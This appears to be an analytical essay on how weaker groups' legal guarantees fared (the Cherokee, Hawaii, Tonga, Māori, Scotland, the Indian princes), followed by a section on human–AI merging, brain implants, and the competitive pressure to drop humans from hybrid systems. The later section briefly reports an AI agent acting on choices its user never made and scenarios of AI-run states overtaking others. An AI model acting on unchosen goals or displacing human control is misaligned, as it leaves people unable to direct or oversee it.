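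Georgia sentenced a missionary, Samuel Worcester, to four years' hard labour for living in Cherokee country without a state licence. In March 1832, the United States Supreme Court held in *Worcester v. Georgia* that the Cherokee were a distinct community and that Georgia's laws had no force on their territory.

Georgia ignored the ruling. It kept Worcester in prison until January 1833 and gave Cherokee land to white settlers by lottery. President Andrew Jackson favoured removal and did nothing to make the state comply. He probably never said that the chief justice had made his decision and should now enforce it, but the Court had no means of enforcing the ruling itself.

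The treaties still required Cherokee consent before the nation gave up land. In December 1835 about twenty men without authority from the Cherokee government signed the Treaty of New Echota, which exchanged all the eastern land for land in the west and $5 million. The principal chief, John Ross, sent Congress a protest with more than 15,000 names. The Senate approved the treaty by 31 votes to 15. Approval required a two-thirds majority, so one changed vote would have defeated it.

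In 1838 and 1839 the government forced perhaps 16,000 Cherokee west. Nobody kept a complete count of the deaths in the camps and on the road. The usual estimate of 4,000 goes back to Elizur Butler, a missionary doctor who had gone to prison with Worcester and who travelled with one of the groups. The demographer Russell Thornton argued in 1984 that 8,000 might be closer.

It is unclear whether the constitution and the lawsuits helped the Cherokee. They may have gained a few years, since the Choctaw and most of the Muscogee, who also lived in the southeast, had already gone west. The Seminole of Florida fought for seven years instead. The army removed most of them, but several hundred held out in the swamps, where their descendants still live. About a thousand Cherokee also stayed in North Carolina, many of them outside the nation's borders on land that they or a white ally held under state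 law.

### The reservations that Congress forgot to abolish

The Treaty of New Echota promised that no state would ever include the new Cherokee land without Cherokee consent. The Cherokee rebuilt their government there, in what is now eastern Oklahoma, and ran their own courts and schools for about sixty years. Settlers later wanted this land as well. In 1903 the Supreme Court held, in a case about another people's treaty, that Congress could override such treaties by law. Between 1898 and 1907 Congress abolished the Cherokee courts, divided the common land into private plots and made the territory part of Oklahoma. Presidents then appointed the principal chief for most of the period until 1971, when Cherokee voters elected one again.

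But Congress had never passed a law that ended the reservations. In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that the Muscogee reservation still existed for the purposes of federal criminal law. The majority reasoned that Congress could have abolished it but had to do so clearly, and that neither the sale of the land nor a century of state government was enough. Oklahoma therefore had no right to try Jimcy McGirt, a Seminole citizen, for crimes committed there. Courts have since applied the decision to the Cherokee and several other reservations, which cover nearly half the state, according to *Oklahoma Supreme Court rejects tribal income tax exemption in wake of McGirt*, published by OCPA, a conservative policy group.

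The decision gave the nations more cases to handle. The Choctaw courts' caseload has grown by 1,000%, according to the headline of KGOU's *6 years post-McGirt ruling, Choctaw court system managing caseload expanded by 1,000%* (2026). The decision did not return land to the nations, and later rulings have limited it. In a 2022 case from the Cherokee reservation, a Supreme Court with one new member held, again by five to four, that Oklahoma may also prosecute non-Native people for crimes against Native people on reservations.

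Oklahoma has so far won in court on taxes. Alicia Stroble, a Muscogee citizen who lives and works on the reservation, argued that the state could not tax her income. The tax commission replied that *McGirt* concerned only a federal criminal law. Native News Online's *Oklahoma Supreme Court Rules Muscogee Citizen Must Pay State Income Taxes* reports that the state's supreme court rejected her case by six votes to three in July 2025. The US Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Skips Case Over Oklahoma Tax on Tribal Citizen* (2026). That refusal leaves the state court's ruling in force without deciding whether it was correct, although the governor celebrated it as a decision to "uphold" the tax in his office's *Governor Stitt Applauds US Supreme Court for Upholding Equal Tax Rules* (2026).

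Other disputes are still in the courts. In November 2026 a federal appeals court heard arguments about whether the Osage reservation still exists (Pablo, 2026, *U.S. appeals court to hear two major Oklahoma tribal sovereignty cases*). At the same sitting, the Muscogee Nation claimed criminal jurisdiction over Native people who are not its citizens, and officials in Tulsa objected (Pablo, 2026, *U.S. appeals court questions Tulsa DA over non-Muscogee jurisdiction*). In another case, a judge let several nations continue their challenge to state hunting and fishing licences (Law360, *Okla. Tribes' Hunting Rights Suits Can Fire Away, Judge Says*).

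### Hawaii and Tonga: who could buy the land

The Polynesian kingdoms of Hawaii and Tonga adopted Western-style constitutions, partly to convince foreign powers that they were civilised states with a right to independence. Hawaii's king granted a constitution in 1840. Tonga's king did the same in 1875, drawing partly on Hawaii's example, but the two kingdoms made opposite choices about land.

Starting in 1848, Hawaii divided its land among the king, the chiefs and the government, and in 1850 it allowed foreigners to buy land outright. The king and his advisers had reason to think private titles would be safer than the old system. A British captain had seized the islands for five months in 1843, and a conqueror might respect private property even if he took over the government. Commoners could claim the plots they farmed, but they received less than 1% of the land. Planters, mostly of American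 and European descent, built a sugar industry that depended on sales to the United States.

The planters and their allies were few, but they had money, weapons and many of the kingdom's offices. In 1887 an armed militia forced King Kalākaua to sign a new constitution, which took away most of his power. The constitution let American and European residents vote without becoming citizens, while its property requirements kept most Hawaiians from voting for the upper house. When his sister, Queen Liliʻuokalani, tried to restore the monarchy's powers in January 1893, a committee of residents overthrew her. The American minister supported the committee, and 162 American sailors and marines came ashore.

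Outside governments failed to protect Hawaii's independence. Britain and France had promised in 1843 not to take the islands, but the United States had not joined them. President Grover Cleveland concluded that the overthrow was wrongful and asked the new government to restore the queen, but it refused, and Congress did not force it to comply. Hawaiians' petitions helped defeat an annexation treaty in 1897. The next year, during a war with Spain that made a Pacific base more valuable, Congress annexed Hawaii by joint resolution, which needed only a simple majority in each house.

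Tonga's king, George Tupou I, had forbidden land sales to foreigners by 1850, and the constitution of 1875 forbade anyone to sell land. Foreigners could lease it, but planters could not build up permanent estates. Later laws entitled every Tongan man to an allotment. In 1900 Tonga accepted British protection, which gave Britain control of its foreign relations. Britain sometimes interfered well beyond foreign relations, and in 1905 it pressed the king into accepting its advice on other important matters. Tonga regained full independence in 1970. It still has its monarchy and its ban on land sales, though reforms in 2010 gave elected commoners a majority in parliament.

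Land law alone may not explain the different outcomes, because the kingdoms differed in other ways too. Foreign diseases had reduced the number of Hawaiians and part-Hawaiians, who by 1890 made up only about 45% of Hawaii's population. Most of the newcomers were plantation workers from Asia and Portugal. Tonga had only a few hundred foreign residents. Hawaii was also more useful to a great power, because it had Pearl Harbor and lay on the route between America and Asia. In Tonga, Britain mainly wanted to keep Germany out, and it could do so cheaply by protecting the Tongan king.

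Some of these differences may have resulted from the land law. Planters brought in most of Hawaii's workers, and they might have invested less if they could only lease land. But the land law can't explain the harbour. Hawaii would still have attracted American attention without land sales, and Tonga's constitution might not have kept the navies away if Tonga had had Pearl Harbor. Comparing the two supports, at most, the claim that land sales helped create a wealthy group inside Hawaii with a reason to overthrow its government.

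Hawaiians have kept some separate institutions. A 1921 law set aside about 200,000 acres for people with at least half Hawaiian ancestry, and the state created an Office of Hawaiian Affairs in 1978. Only Hawaiians could elect its trustees until 2000, when the US Supreme Court struck down that rule because it restricted the vote by race.

### Four seats for Māori

In 1840 more than 500 Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi with the British Crown. The English and Māori texts differ on how much authority the chiefs gave up. Māori greatly outnumbered the settlers, so the settlers largely welcomed an 1852 voting law that excluded most Māori, according to Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia. The law required voters to hold property individually, and Māori mostly held land in common.

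Parliament created four Māori seats in 1867, after several years of war over land. According to Taonui's *Ngā māngai*, it intended to abolish them after five years because it expected Māori to hold individual land titles by then. That took much longer, and Parliament made the seats permanent in 1876. NZHistory's *Early elections* notes that the first Māori members all came from tribes that had fought on the Crown's side or stayed neutral. Settlers compromised on four seats because members from the South Island feared that more Māori seats in the north would reduce their own influence.

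When New Zealand created Māori seats in its parliament, there were about 60,000 Māori and 250,000 settlers. Māori had four of the 76 seats, while a proportional share would have been about 15. *Māori Representation in a Shrunken Parliament* (Christoffel, 2018) shows that this under-representation nearly disappeared for half a century, although many accounts describe it as lasting without a break until the 1990s.

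In 1887 there were 10,492 Māori for each Māori seat and 6,630 Pākehā (New Zealanders of European descent) for each European seat, a gap of 58%. The government was deep in debt and proposed to shrink parliament by abolishing about a quarter of the European seats and one of the four Māori seats. The Māori members objected, and the House voted by a majority of 19 to keep all four. Opponents accused the Māori members of trading their votes for the seats, which they denied. The European seats fell from 91 to 70, and the gap shrank to 17% by 1890 and was gone by 1896. From 1908 to 1931, Māori had up to 18% fewer people per seat than Pākehā.

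In the 1887 vote, a small minority got its way against a government's original proposal. But the members did not win proportional representation itself, which officials had promised in 1885 and dropped within a year. Parity came because Parliament wanted to save money and then froze the number of seats, while the Māori population was falling or growing more slowly than the Pākehā population. The early figures are rough because officials estimated the number of Māori in their districts. When the Māori population later grew quickly, Parliament kept the number of Māori seats at four, and a large gap in representation returned from 1943. Māori voters also had no secret ballot until 1937, nearly seventy years after Pākehā voters got one.

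Even four seats could matter when the other parties were evenly matched. Labour held all four after the 1946 election and had a House majority of exactly four. At other times governments could ignore them. In 2003 a court ruled that Māori might be able to prove customary ownership of parts of the foreshore and seabed, and Parliament passed a law the next year that closed off such claims. Many Māori voters then moved to a new Māori party, which won four of the Māori seats in 2005. The party later supported a National Party government and got the law replaced in 2011, though many of the law's critics were still dissatisfied.

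In 1996 New Zealand began electing parliament by a mixed system, in which a party's share of the national vote largely determines its number of seats. Parliament kept the Māori seats and tied their number to the number of voters on a separate Māori roll. There were five Māori seats in 1996, and there have been seven since 2002. About half of eligible Māori voters are on that roll, and there would be 13 or 14 seats if all of them joined it, according to The Spinoff's *The Māori seats explained*.

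### The Waitangi Tribunal and the 2026 election

Parliament set up the Waitangi Tribunal in 1975 to hear claims that the Crown had broken the treaty. At first it could examine only new breaches, so in 1977 it rejected a claim about land lost earlier at Bastion Point in Auckland. A 1985 law let it hear claims about breaches since 1840, as the NZ Herald explains. The Tribunal mostly makes recommendations rather than binding decisions, though it can order the return of certain former state land. Its findings have helped many tribes win apologies, money and land in negotiated settlements.

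Recent governments have shown how little the Waitangi Tribunal can do when they disagree with it. In April 2025, after very large protests, Parliament voted down a bill that would have redefined the treaty's principles. Guenzler (2025) reports in *NZ Government to review Treaty of Waitangi Act* that the government then announced a review of the law that governs the Tribunal. The government was also reviewing references to the treaty in other laws, because two of the governing parties, National and New Zealand First, had agreed to do so when they formed their coalition. The Ministry of Justice's *Review of legislation including reference to the principles of the Treaty* describes this second review as separate from the defeated bill.

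In February 2026 Cabinet decided to change such clauses in 18 laws, repealing some and reducing the rest to, at most, a duty to "take into account" the treaty. After an urgent inquiry, the Waitangi Tribunal (2026) reported in July that the Crown had breached treaty principles and called for a halt. Ministers went ahead with the plan. The ACT party's leader, David Seymour, complained that the Tribunal's members thought of themselves as "some sort of alternative government", according to Te Ao Māori News' *Government rejects Tribunal call to halt Treaty clause review* (2026).

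The election of November 2026 left the Tribunal's future open. The governing parties won 65 of 130 seats, one short of a majority, while Labour, the Greens and Te Pāti Māori won 58 (MacManus, 2026, *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?*). Opportunity, which had no seats in the previous parliament, won the other seven. ACT campaigned on winding up the Tribunal, and New Zealand First also planned to abolish it (Otago Daily Times, *New Zealand First announces plan to abolish Waitangi Tribunal*). Opportunity wants the Tribunal left alone and has called this a bottom line. Coalition talks were still going on as of 1 December (Chapman, 2026, *Untangling the spider’s web of coalition negotiations*).

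Te Pāti Māori won five of the seven Māori seats, although its share of the national vote would have entitled it to only one seat. It keeps the other four as extra seats, which enlarge the House. Oliver (2026) reports in *David Seymour wants a Māori seats referendum* that ACT blames the Māori seats for this and may ask for a binding referendum on abolishing them. Te Pāti Māori replies that the seats are part of how the Crown honours the treaty that gives it its authority.

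Māori make up less than a fifth of the population. In a referendum where they cast 18% of the votes and 85% of them voted to keep the Māori seats, the seats would still be abolished if 58% of other voters opposed them. Parliament could also abolish the seats by a simple majority without a referendum, whereas changing the basic rules for general seats requires a 75% vote in Parliament or a referendum. The Greens want the same protection for the Māori seats.

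Opponents reply that Māori no longer need separate seats. *Meet the nine new Māori MPs entering parliament* (Rātana, 2026) reports that the preliminary count gave 36 places, about 27% of the total, to members of Māori descent, so Māori are well represented as individuals. But half of New Zealand First's members are of Māori descent, and their party wants to abolish both the Tribunal and the seats. Māori MPs elected by all voters may reasonably disagree about what is good for Māori, but they do not have to answer to a Māori electorate, as the holders of the seven seats do.

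### Scotland: terms without a veto

Scotland and England had shared a monarch since 1603 but kept separate parliaments until 1707. England wanted a union mainly to ensure that Scotland accepted the same Protestant succession and did not become a base for France. Many leading Scots wanted access to English trade and colonies. Some had also lost heavily in a failed colony in Panama, and the union treaty offered compensation for those losses. The treaty merged the two parliaments but kept Scotland's private law and courts, and accompanying laws secured its Presbyterian church and universities. The church continued to supervise parish schools.

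Scotland received 16 seats in the House of Lords and 45 of the 558 in the House of Commons. Its share of the Commons, about 8%, was half its share of the population but much more than its share of taxes. Parliament could change Scots private law if the change was for the "evident utility" of people in Scotland. The treaty did not specify who would judge that, so in practice Parliament did.

Parliament broke or stretched the terms of the union within a few years. In 1712 it restored the right of landowners to choose parish ministers, which many Scots thought a breach of the church settlement. The next year a motion to dissolve the union failed in the Lords by only four votes. After the Jacobite rising of 1745, which tried to put the exiled Stuarts back on the throne, Parliament abolished the private courts of Scottish landowners, which the treaty had protected as property, but it compensated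 the owners. The dispute about ministers continued, and in 1843 more than a third of the clergy left to form a new church. Parliament repealed the 1712 law in 1874.

Yet most of the arrangement survived. After 1746 there was no realistic prospect that Scotland would choose its own king or help France restore the Stuarts, so England had lost its main reasons for the bargain. Scotland still has its own courts, private law, schools and national church. These rights therefore pass the test of outlasting the conditions that produced them.

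Scotland's institutions survived partly because few people in England stood to gain by abolishing them. An English landowner could have gained land by removing Scots as the Cherokee were removed, but replacing Scots contract law would have brought him only trouble. Scottish lawyers, ministers and teachers ran the institutions and had good reason to defend them. Many Scots also did well in the army, the empire and British politics, so the two elites came to share interests.

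Scotland had limited influence over joint decisions. Scottish members of Parliament could not outvote the English on a tax, and in the 1980s many Scots objected that they were living under Conservative governments they had not elected. The Conservatives won only 10 of Scotland's 72 seats in 1987, but in 1989 they introduced an unpopular local tax there, a year before introducing it in England.

Scotland regained a parliament through votes rather than through the old treaty. In a 1979 referendum, 52% of voters supported an assembly, but they made up only 33% of the electorate, and the law required 40%. In 1997, 74% voted for a parliament. The Labour government that called this second referendum held most of Scotland's seats at Westminster and feared losing voters to the Scottish National Party. The new parliament first met in 1999 and controls most domestic policy.

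The Scottish Parliament still rests on laws that the British parliament can change. A 2016 law says it is permanent unless Scottish voters decide otherwise in a referendum, but many lawyers doubt that one British parliament can bind the next. In 2022 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the Scottish Parliament could not hold a referendum on independence without British consent. Governing Scotland after abolishing its parliament would be harder than passing the law to abolish it.

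### The Indian princes: a guarantee that lasted two decades

When British rule ended in 1947, more than 550 princely states covered about two-fifths of the subcontinent. Their rulers had depended on Britain and could hardly survive alone between India and Pakistan. Those who joined India handed over only defence, foreign affairs and communications at first. Over the next two years, the Indian government persuaded or pressed them to give up their remaining powers, and it took Hyderabad, the richest state, by force.

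In return, the princes kept their titles, their private property and a tax-free yearly payment called a privy purse. The payments initially totaled about 58 million rupees a year. India's 1950 constitution guaranteed them. Vallabhbhai Patel, the minister who had arranged the mergers, told the constituent assembly that breaking the promise would be a breach of faith. But the princes had already handed over their armies and administrations and had no way to take them back.

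By the late 1960s many Indian voters saw the payments as an insult in a poor country. In September 1970 Indira Gandhi's government tried to abolish them by constitutional amendment. The upper house voted 149 to 75 in favour, one vote short of the required two-thirds. The next day the president, on the government's advice, withdrew recognition from every prince. The princes sued, and in December the Supreme Court ruled the order invalid.

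Gandhi then called an early election and won a large majority. In December 1971 parliament passed an amendment that abolished the titles and payments, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1993. The princes' constitutional rights, the court that enforced them and the two-thirds rule delayed abolition by about a year.

The princes were a ruling class rather than a people, and most of their former subjects gained more from elected government than they lost. Some princes turned their palaces into hotels or won seats in parliament under the new rules, so their families stayed rich and influential.

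### Who could amend, and who could enforce

The table describes each arrangement at the time the stronger side put it under pressure.

| Weaker side | Own land base | Own institutions | Veto over changes | Outside enforcement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherokee, 1830s | Yes, held in common | Yes | On paper, over land | A court without force | Lost the land |
| Hawaii, 1887–98 | Largely sold or leased | Yes | King's, until 1887 | None that worked | Lost the state |
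| Tonga, from 1875 | Yes, not for sale | Yes | King and nobles | Britain, for its own reasons | Kept both |
| Māori seats | Small part of former land | Tribunal and seats | No | None against Parliament | Seats remain, but insecure |
| Scotland, from 1707 | Yes | Law, church, schools | No | None against Parliament | Mostly kept; parliament regained |
| Indian princes, 1970–71 | Private estates only | No longer | No | A court, until the amendment | Lost payments and titles |

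In every case, the side that controlled changes to the law could eventually use them to get what it wanted, if it wanted it enough. The Cherokee won in the US Supreme Court, but Georgia defied the ruling. When the Indian princes won in their country's highest court, parliament amended the constitution to get around the decision. Outside enforcement was reliable only where the enforcer had its own reason to act, as Britain did in Tonga, and the protected side had to give up control over its foreign policy in return.

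Special majorities help only a group that is large enough. If a change requires a fraction T of the votes, a group must hold more than 1 − T of them to block it alone. Scotland's 8% of the Commons could have blocked changes to the treaty only if they had required about 92% of the vote. The 36 Māori members in the preliminary count hold 27%, so under a 75% rule they could narrowly block a change if they all voted together. Under New Zealand's present rule for the Māori seats, they would need half the votes. Even under a 75% rule, a referendum could still approve the change, and Parliament could repeal the rule itself by a simple majority, though by convention it does not.

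Scotland is the main difficulty for any explanation based on vetoes, because it kept many of its institutions without one. Those institutions placed little burden on the majority, whereas powerful people wanted the Cherokee land, the Hawaiian harbour and the money paid to the princes. Perhaps the outcome depends mostly on how much the stronger side would gain by breaking the rules, and vetoes and courts decide only the closer cases. That would also explain why Parliament ended landowners' private courts in Scotland but left contract law alone.

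A land base seems to help by keeping a people together and by limiting how many outsiders gain a stake in overturning its government. But land also attracts those who want it, as the Cherokee found. The Cherokee's own institutions did not save them in the 1830s either, but did help them continue as a people afterwards, with a government that could later bring claims. The princes had given up their own institutions, and when the payments to them ended, they had no common organisation strong enough to demand something in return.

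Half a dozen cases cannot show how much each feature matters, because they differ in too many other ways. The weaker peoples with the strongest hold on land or the strongest institutions may also have had them because they were already stronger than the others.

### Rights that lay dormant

Some rights had no practical effect for generations and then became enforceable again. Oklahoma governed the Muscogee reservation as ordinary state territory for 113 years before *McGirt*. New Zealand's chief justice called the Treaty of Waitangi a "simple nullity" in 1877, and a century later it was the basis of claims worth large sums. The weaker side had not kept its influence in the meantime in either case, so the revival should not count as preservation, and it does little for those who died before it. But a revived right is more than a trace, because living people can use it to win something that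 others would rather not give them.

Guarantees could be revived only if their text had not been clearly repealed, a surviving group could claim under it, and a court or legislature was willing to consider the claim. The princes' guarantees did not meet the first condition, because parliament had deleted them from the constitution. Native Hawaiians have a surviving community, and in 1993 Congress formally apologized for the American part in the overthrow of the kingdom. In 2009, however, the US Supreme Court held that the apology did not affect the state's title to the land the kingdom had once owned.

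A revived right also depends on the institutions that neglected it. In his *McGirt* dissent, Chief Justice John Roberts warned that the decision could create "significant uncertainty" about Oklahoma's authority, according to Rowland's report on the tax case. Congress could end that uncertainty by disestablishing the reservation, which it failed to do a century ago, and no Native nation could veto the law.

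The Treaty of New Echota contains another such right, entitling the Cherokee to a delegate in the House of Representatives whenever Congress provides for one. The Cherokee Nation named its first delegate, Kim Teehee, in 2019. A House committee held a hearing on seating a Cherokee delegate in 2022, but it ended without a decision to seat her.

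## Joining human minds and bodies to AI

The weaker peoples in these histories had to rely on courts and parliaments that the stronger side controlled. People who want to join human minds to AI hope to avoid that position, because a merged humanity would have no separate, stronger party to bargain with.

### What the advocates expect

Elon Musk proposes the most literal form of integration with AI. In 2017 he told the writer Tim Urban that AI could become a "tertiary layer" of the mind, after the limbic system, which deals with hunger, fear and other drives, and the cortex, which does most of the reasoning. People don't credit their cortex when they solve a problem, and Musk expects that they won't credit the AI layer for its answers either. Urban's account, quoted at length in niplav's *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, adds that disagreeing with one's AI would feel like arguing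 with oneself. *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* (Olson, 2026) reports that Musk still presents Neuralink's implants as a way for humans to keep pace with superintelligent systems that might go wrong. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's effort to build such systems, wants to put off having children until implants can make them more intelligent.

Sam Altman has a looser idea of merging. In *The Merge*, he wrote that it could mean electrodes in the brain or a very close friendship with a chatbot. He thought it had already begun, because phones controlled what people did and search engines determined what they thought. He found it very hard to resist the algorithms himself, so by his own account the first years of the merge had left him with less control over his life. In a later essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, he expected the merge to happen slowly, with some people choosing to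 "plug in" and many others living much as before.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and Google researcher who has predicted a merger of humans and AI for decades, thinks external devices slow down people's access to AI. "Ultimately, we want to merge [the smartphone] with the brain," he said in September 2026 (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*). Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* goes further and says it is hard to imagine how humans could keep their collective grasp on the world without some fusion with machines.

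In his April 2026 TED talk, *Why humans should merge with AI*, D. Scott Phoenix, an entrepreneur who spent years building AI, urged people to "eat the AI" much as one cell took in another about two billion years ago. The descendants of that inner cell became mitochondria, which now supply most of the energy in animal and plant cells. Phoenix argues that AI will replace humans if it stays separate, according to Recall's summary of the talk, *Why Humans Should Merge with AI* (2026). He expects people to resist implants at first, as many resisted smartphones, and to give in once their colleagues have them. "The advantages of integration will be hard to compete with," he said, as the Center for Genetics and Society (2026) reports.

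### What implants can do in late 2026

The best evidence of what a brain implant can do in daily life comes from one 45-year-old man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes his case. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes, in four small grids, in the part of his brain that controls speech. When he tries to speak, software estimates every 80 milliseconds which sounds he intends, and a language model turns them into likely words.

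He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. He produced almost two million words with it, controlled his own computer and kept a full-time job. His carers needed about 20 minutes a day to connect the equipment, because wires still run through his skin.

*From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, a 2026 review, gives figures for two earlier speech implants. The table compares them with the results Card and colleagues report. Ordinary conversation runs at about 150 words per minute.

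| System and task | Words per minute | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier implant, vocabulary of 125,000 words | 62 | 23.8% of words wrong |
| Earlier implant with an animated face | 78 | 25% of words wrong |
| Card and colleagues, set sentences, aloud | 31 | Less than 1% of words wrong |
| Card and colleagues, set sentences, silent | 50 | 3.5% of words wrong |
| Card and colleagues, daily life | 56 | 92% of sentences at least mostly correct |

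The main progress since the earlier systems has been in accuracy and reliability, not speed. But in daily life only 53% of sentences came out exactly right the first time. The language model also makes fluent errors. For example, the man rated the sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as mostly correct.

Neuralink has implanted its device in more people than its rivals have, mostly to let them move a cursor. It counts more than 30 participants so far. In late November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let the company begin a pivotal trial in people with ALS (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). A pivotal trial produces the main evidence for an application to sell a device. The company has not said how many people will take part or how long the trial will last, and success would not guarantee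 permission to sell the implant (Silverman, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*).

Paradromics, a company in Texas, announced in September that the first person with its speech implant had talked with her grandchildren by phone. Until October, volunteers for its study had to live within four hours' drive of a clinic, but Paradromics can now recruit throughout the United States.

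Other companies want to avoid opening the skull. Subsense, which Kurzweil now advises, plans to send nanoparticles into the brain through the nose and control them with a magnetic cap. It is still experimenting on mice. Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, raised about $250 million in January from OpenAI and others, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026). OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes Merge Labs' work as research into new kinds of interface, with the long-term mission of "bridging biological and artificial intelligence".

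These devices restore abilities that most people already have. The speech systems also work in only one direction, picking up the commands the brain sends to the muscles. The essay *Superintelligence, Superintimate* compares this to mending a broken wire between intention and action. The systems don't read private thoughts or put an AI's ideas into anyone's head. Other implants do send signals into the brain, for example to restore hearing or control tremor, but nobody has used one to make a healthy person better at reasoning.

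### Would a faster link help?

Musk has often complained that people can only get their thoughts into a computer as fast as they can type. If typing speed is the limit, an implant that doesn't rely on the fingers should make a large difference.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the Caltech neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated how much information human behaviour carries, measured in bits. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A very good typist writes 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister got similar figures for people who play fast video games or solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. They estimated that the senses take in about a billion bits per second, so the brain discards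 nearly all of this information before acting.

By the same conversion, the man with ALS communicates at 56 × 5 / 60, or 4.7 bits per second. Ordinary speech at 150 words a minute carries about 12.5. A perfect speech implant would therefore help him a great deal, but it would do little for someone who can already talk to a computer. Zheng and Meister predicted that Musk would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second, and could get the same result with a telephone.

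According to Paradromics' *Platform*, the company's technology has exceeded 200 bits per second. That figure measures how much information the hardware can carry, so it doesn't contradict the limit above. In the test the company published in 2025, the signals came from sheep listening to musical tones. Hearing is one of the fast incoming channels, so the result doesn't show that a person could make decisions at 200 bits per second.

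Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski argued in 2025 that the estimate leaves out the continuous, mostly unconscious control of the body, such as the corrections that keep a walker upright on rough ground. They have a good case about the brain as a whole, but their argument supports the augmentation claim less, because directing an AI requires deliberate choices. Brains might also learn to use a new channel in ways that typing and speech don't allow, but nobody has shown this yet.

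A person can have great influence while communicating very little information. A chief executive who chooses between two takeover bids communicates a single bit, and thousands of people may lose their jobs as a result. Understanding the bids takes much longer than communicating the choice. Kitamura (2025) turns this into a simple model in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*. The model assumes that the thinking that makes someone's consent genuine has to happen in that person's own brain. A machine can prepare the decision, but the brain's capacity to take in what the machine sends limits genuine consent, however powerful the machine becomes. This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, and someone who accepted Musk's tertiary layer would reject it because they would consider the machine's thinking the person's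 own. Kitamura proposes adding lab-grown brain tissue to get past the limit, but this might change who the person is.

In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, former OpenAI researcher Bashkansky (2026) describes a morning she predicts for 2027, when a headband turns her vague thoughts into instructions. While making coffee, she briefly remembers that she is having lunch with a job candidate the next day. Her AI agent decides that an updated chart would be useful for the conversation and assigns another agent to make it. She presents the AI as a "natural, joyful extension of you". This could well be pleasant and useful, but she never chose to have the chart updated, and an AI has to make more of these choices when people spell out less of what they want.

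### The shrinking human share

The computer scientist Hugo de Garis argued in *The Artilect War* (2005) that merging would be pointless in the long run, because a computer could have so much more processing power than a brain that a hybrid would differ very little from a pure machine.

Suppose the human and the machine start out contributing equally, and the machine's contribution then doubles every year while the human's stays the same. After n years the human share is 1/(1 + 2ⁿ). After ten years that is 1/1,025, or about 0.1%. The human share falls only because the machine's contribution grows, whereas in the dilution of a population, newcomers take the place of residents.

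Improving the human part helps for a while. niplav points out that an implant gives people a constant-factor advantage, which a growing machine will cancel. If an implant doubles what a person can do, it offsets one doubling of the machine, which takes one year in this example. A tenfold improvement offsets a little over three years of growth.

| Years | Human share, unimproved | Human share, ten times more capable |
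|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 91% |
| 5 | 3% | 24% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 15 | 0.003% | 0.03% |

In 2001, after Stephen Hawking called for humans to improve themselves, Kurzweil supported connecting brains to computers but expected this to keep humans level with AI for only a couple of extra decades.

Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy wrote in a 2015 survey of ideas about AI risk that the outcome of joining a mind to AI depends on how the machine part works. An extension built on the same principles as the brain, and added gradually, might do most of the hybrid's thinking and still have the person's character and values. No such extension exists, and current AI systems work very differently from brains. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that connecting to something so foreign could change what a person wants. In 2004, Nick Bostrom imagined an extreme case in which people hand over one skill after another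 to modules that aren't conscious, until nobody is left who experiences anything.

A small share of the processing can also control the rest. The limbic system does much less reasoning than the cortex, yet people spend much of their intelligence on getting food, comfort and company. Musk relies on this when he hopes that the AI layer will serve the cortex as the cortex serves the limbic system. niplav doubts the comparison, because the two parts of the brain aren't separate minds with different goals, one of them far more intelligent than the other. They also evolved together in the same body, so neither could leave descendants without the other, whereas an AI system can run without the person attached to it.

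### Why rivals would drop the person

Suppose that a project would take a person 100 days, and that a person has to do 10% of the work. If a machine does its 90% a hundred times faster than the person would, the project takes 10.9 days, about nine times less than before. If the machine becomes a thousand times faster, the project still takes 10.1 days. In general, if people do a fraction h of the work and the machine does the rest k times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

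1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

As k grows, the speedup approaches 1/h. If h is 10%, no machine can make the project more than ten times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who described a similar limit on parallel computers in 1967.

A competitor whose machine does all the work, at a thousand times human speed, would finish in two and a half hours. Leaving out the person saves little time when machines are slow, but it saves more with every improvement. If, as Phoenix predicts, people have to accept implants at work because integrated colleagues do better, then firms will also have to drop their integrated staff once machines do better alone. niplav expects hybrids to lose to AI-only systems for this reason. In a 2017 reply to Musk, *The Conversation* similarly argued that people may be useful in such a system at first, but that there will be less reason to include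 them as the machines improve.

Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* imagines two countries run by AI in which humans no longer contribute much to the economy. One devotes itself to its people's comfort, while the other spends less on its people and more on resources and technology. The second grows stronger and may take over the first. The article considers human-AI hybrids a more immediate threat than independent robots, because a company with a human owner and machine staff could combine the machines' abilities with a human desire to dominate.

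The argument holds only if the machine can do the human's share about as well as the human, or the firm can skip that share altogether. Competition must also be strong, and no rule may bind all the competitors at once. Airlines compete hard, and autopilots do most of the flying, but large passenger jets still carry two pilots because regulators require it, so no airline can undercut the others by leaving the cockpit empty. Like the laws in the previous cases, though, such a rule lasts only as long as somebody is willing and able to enforce it.

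### Keeping the goals and a veto

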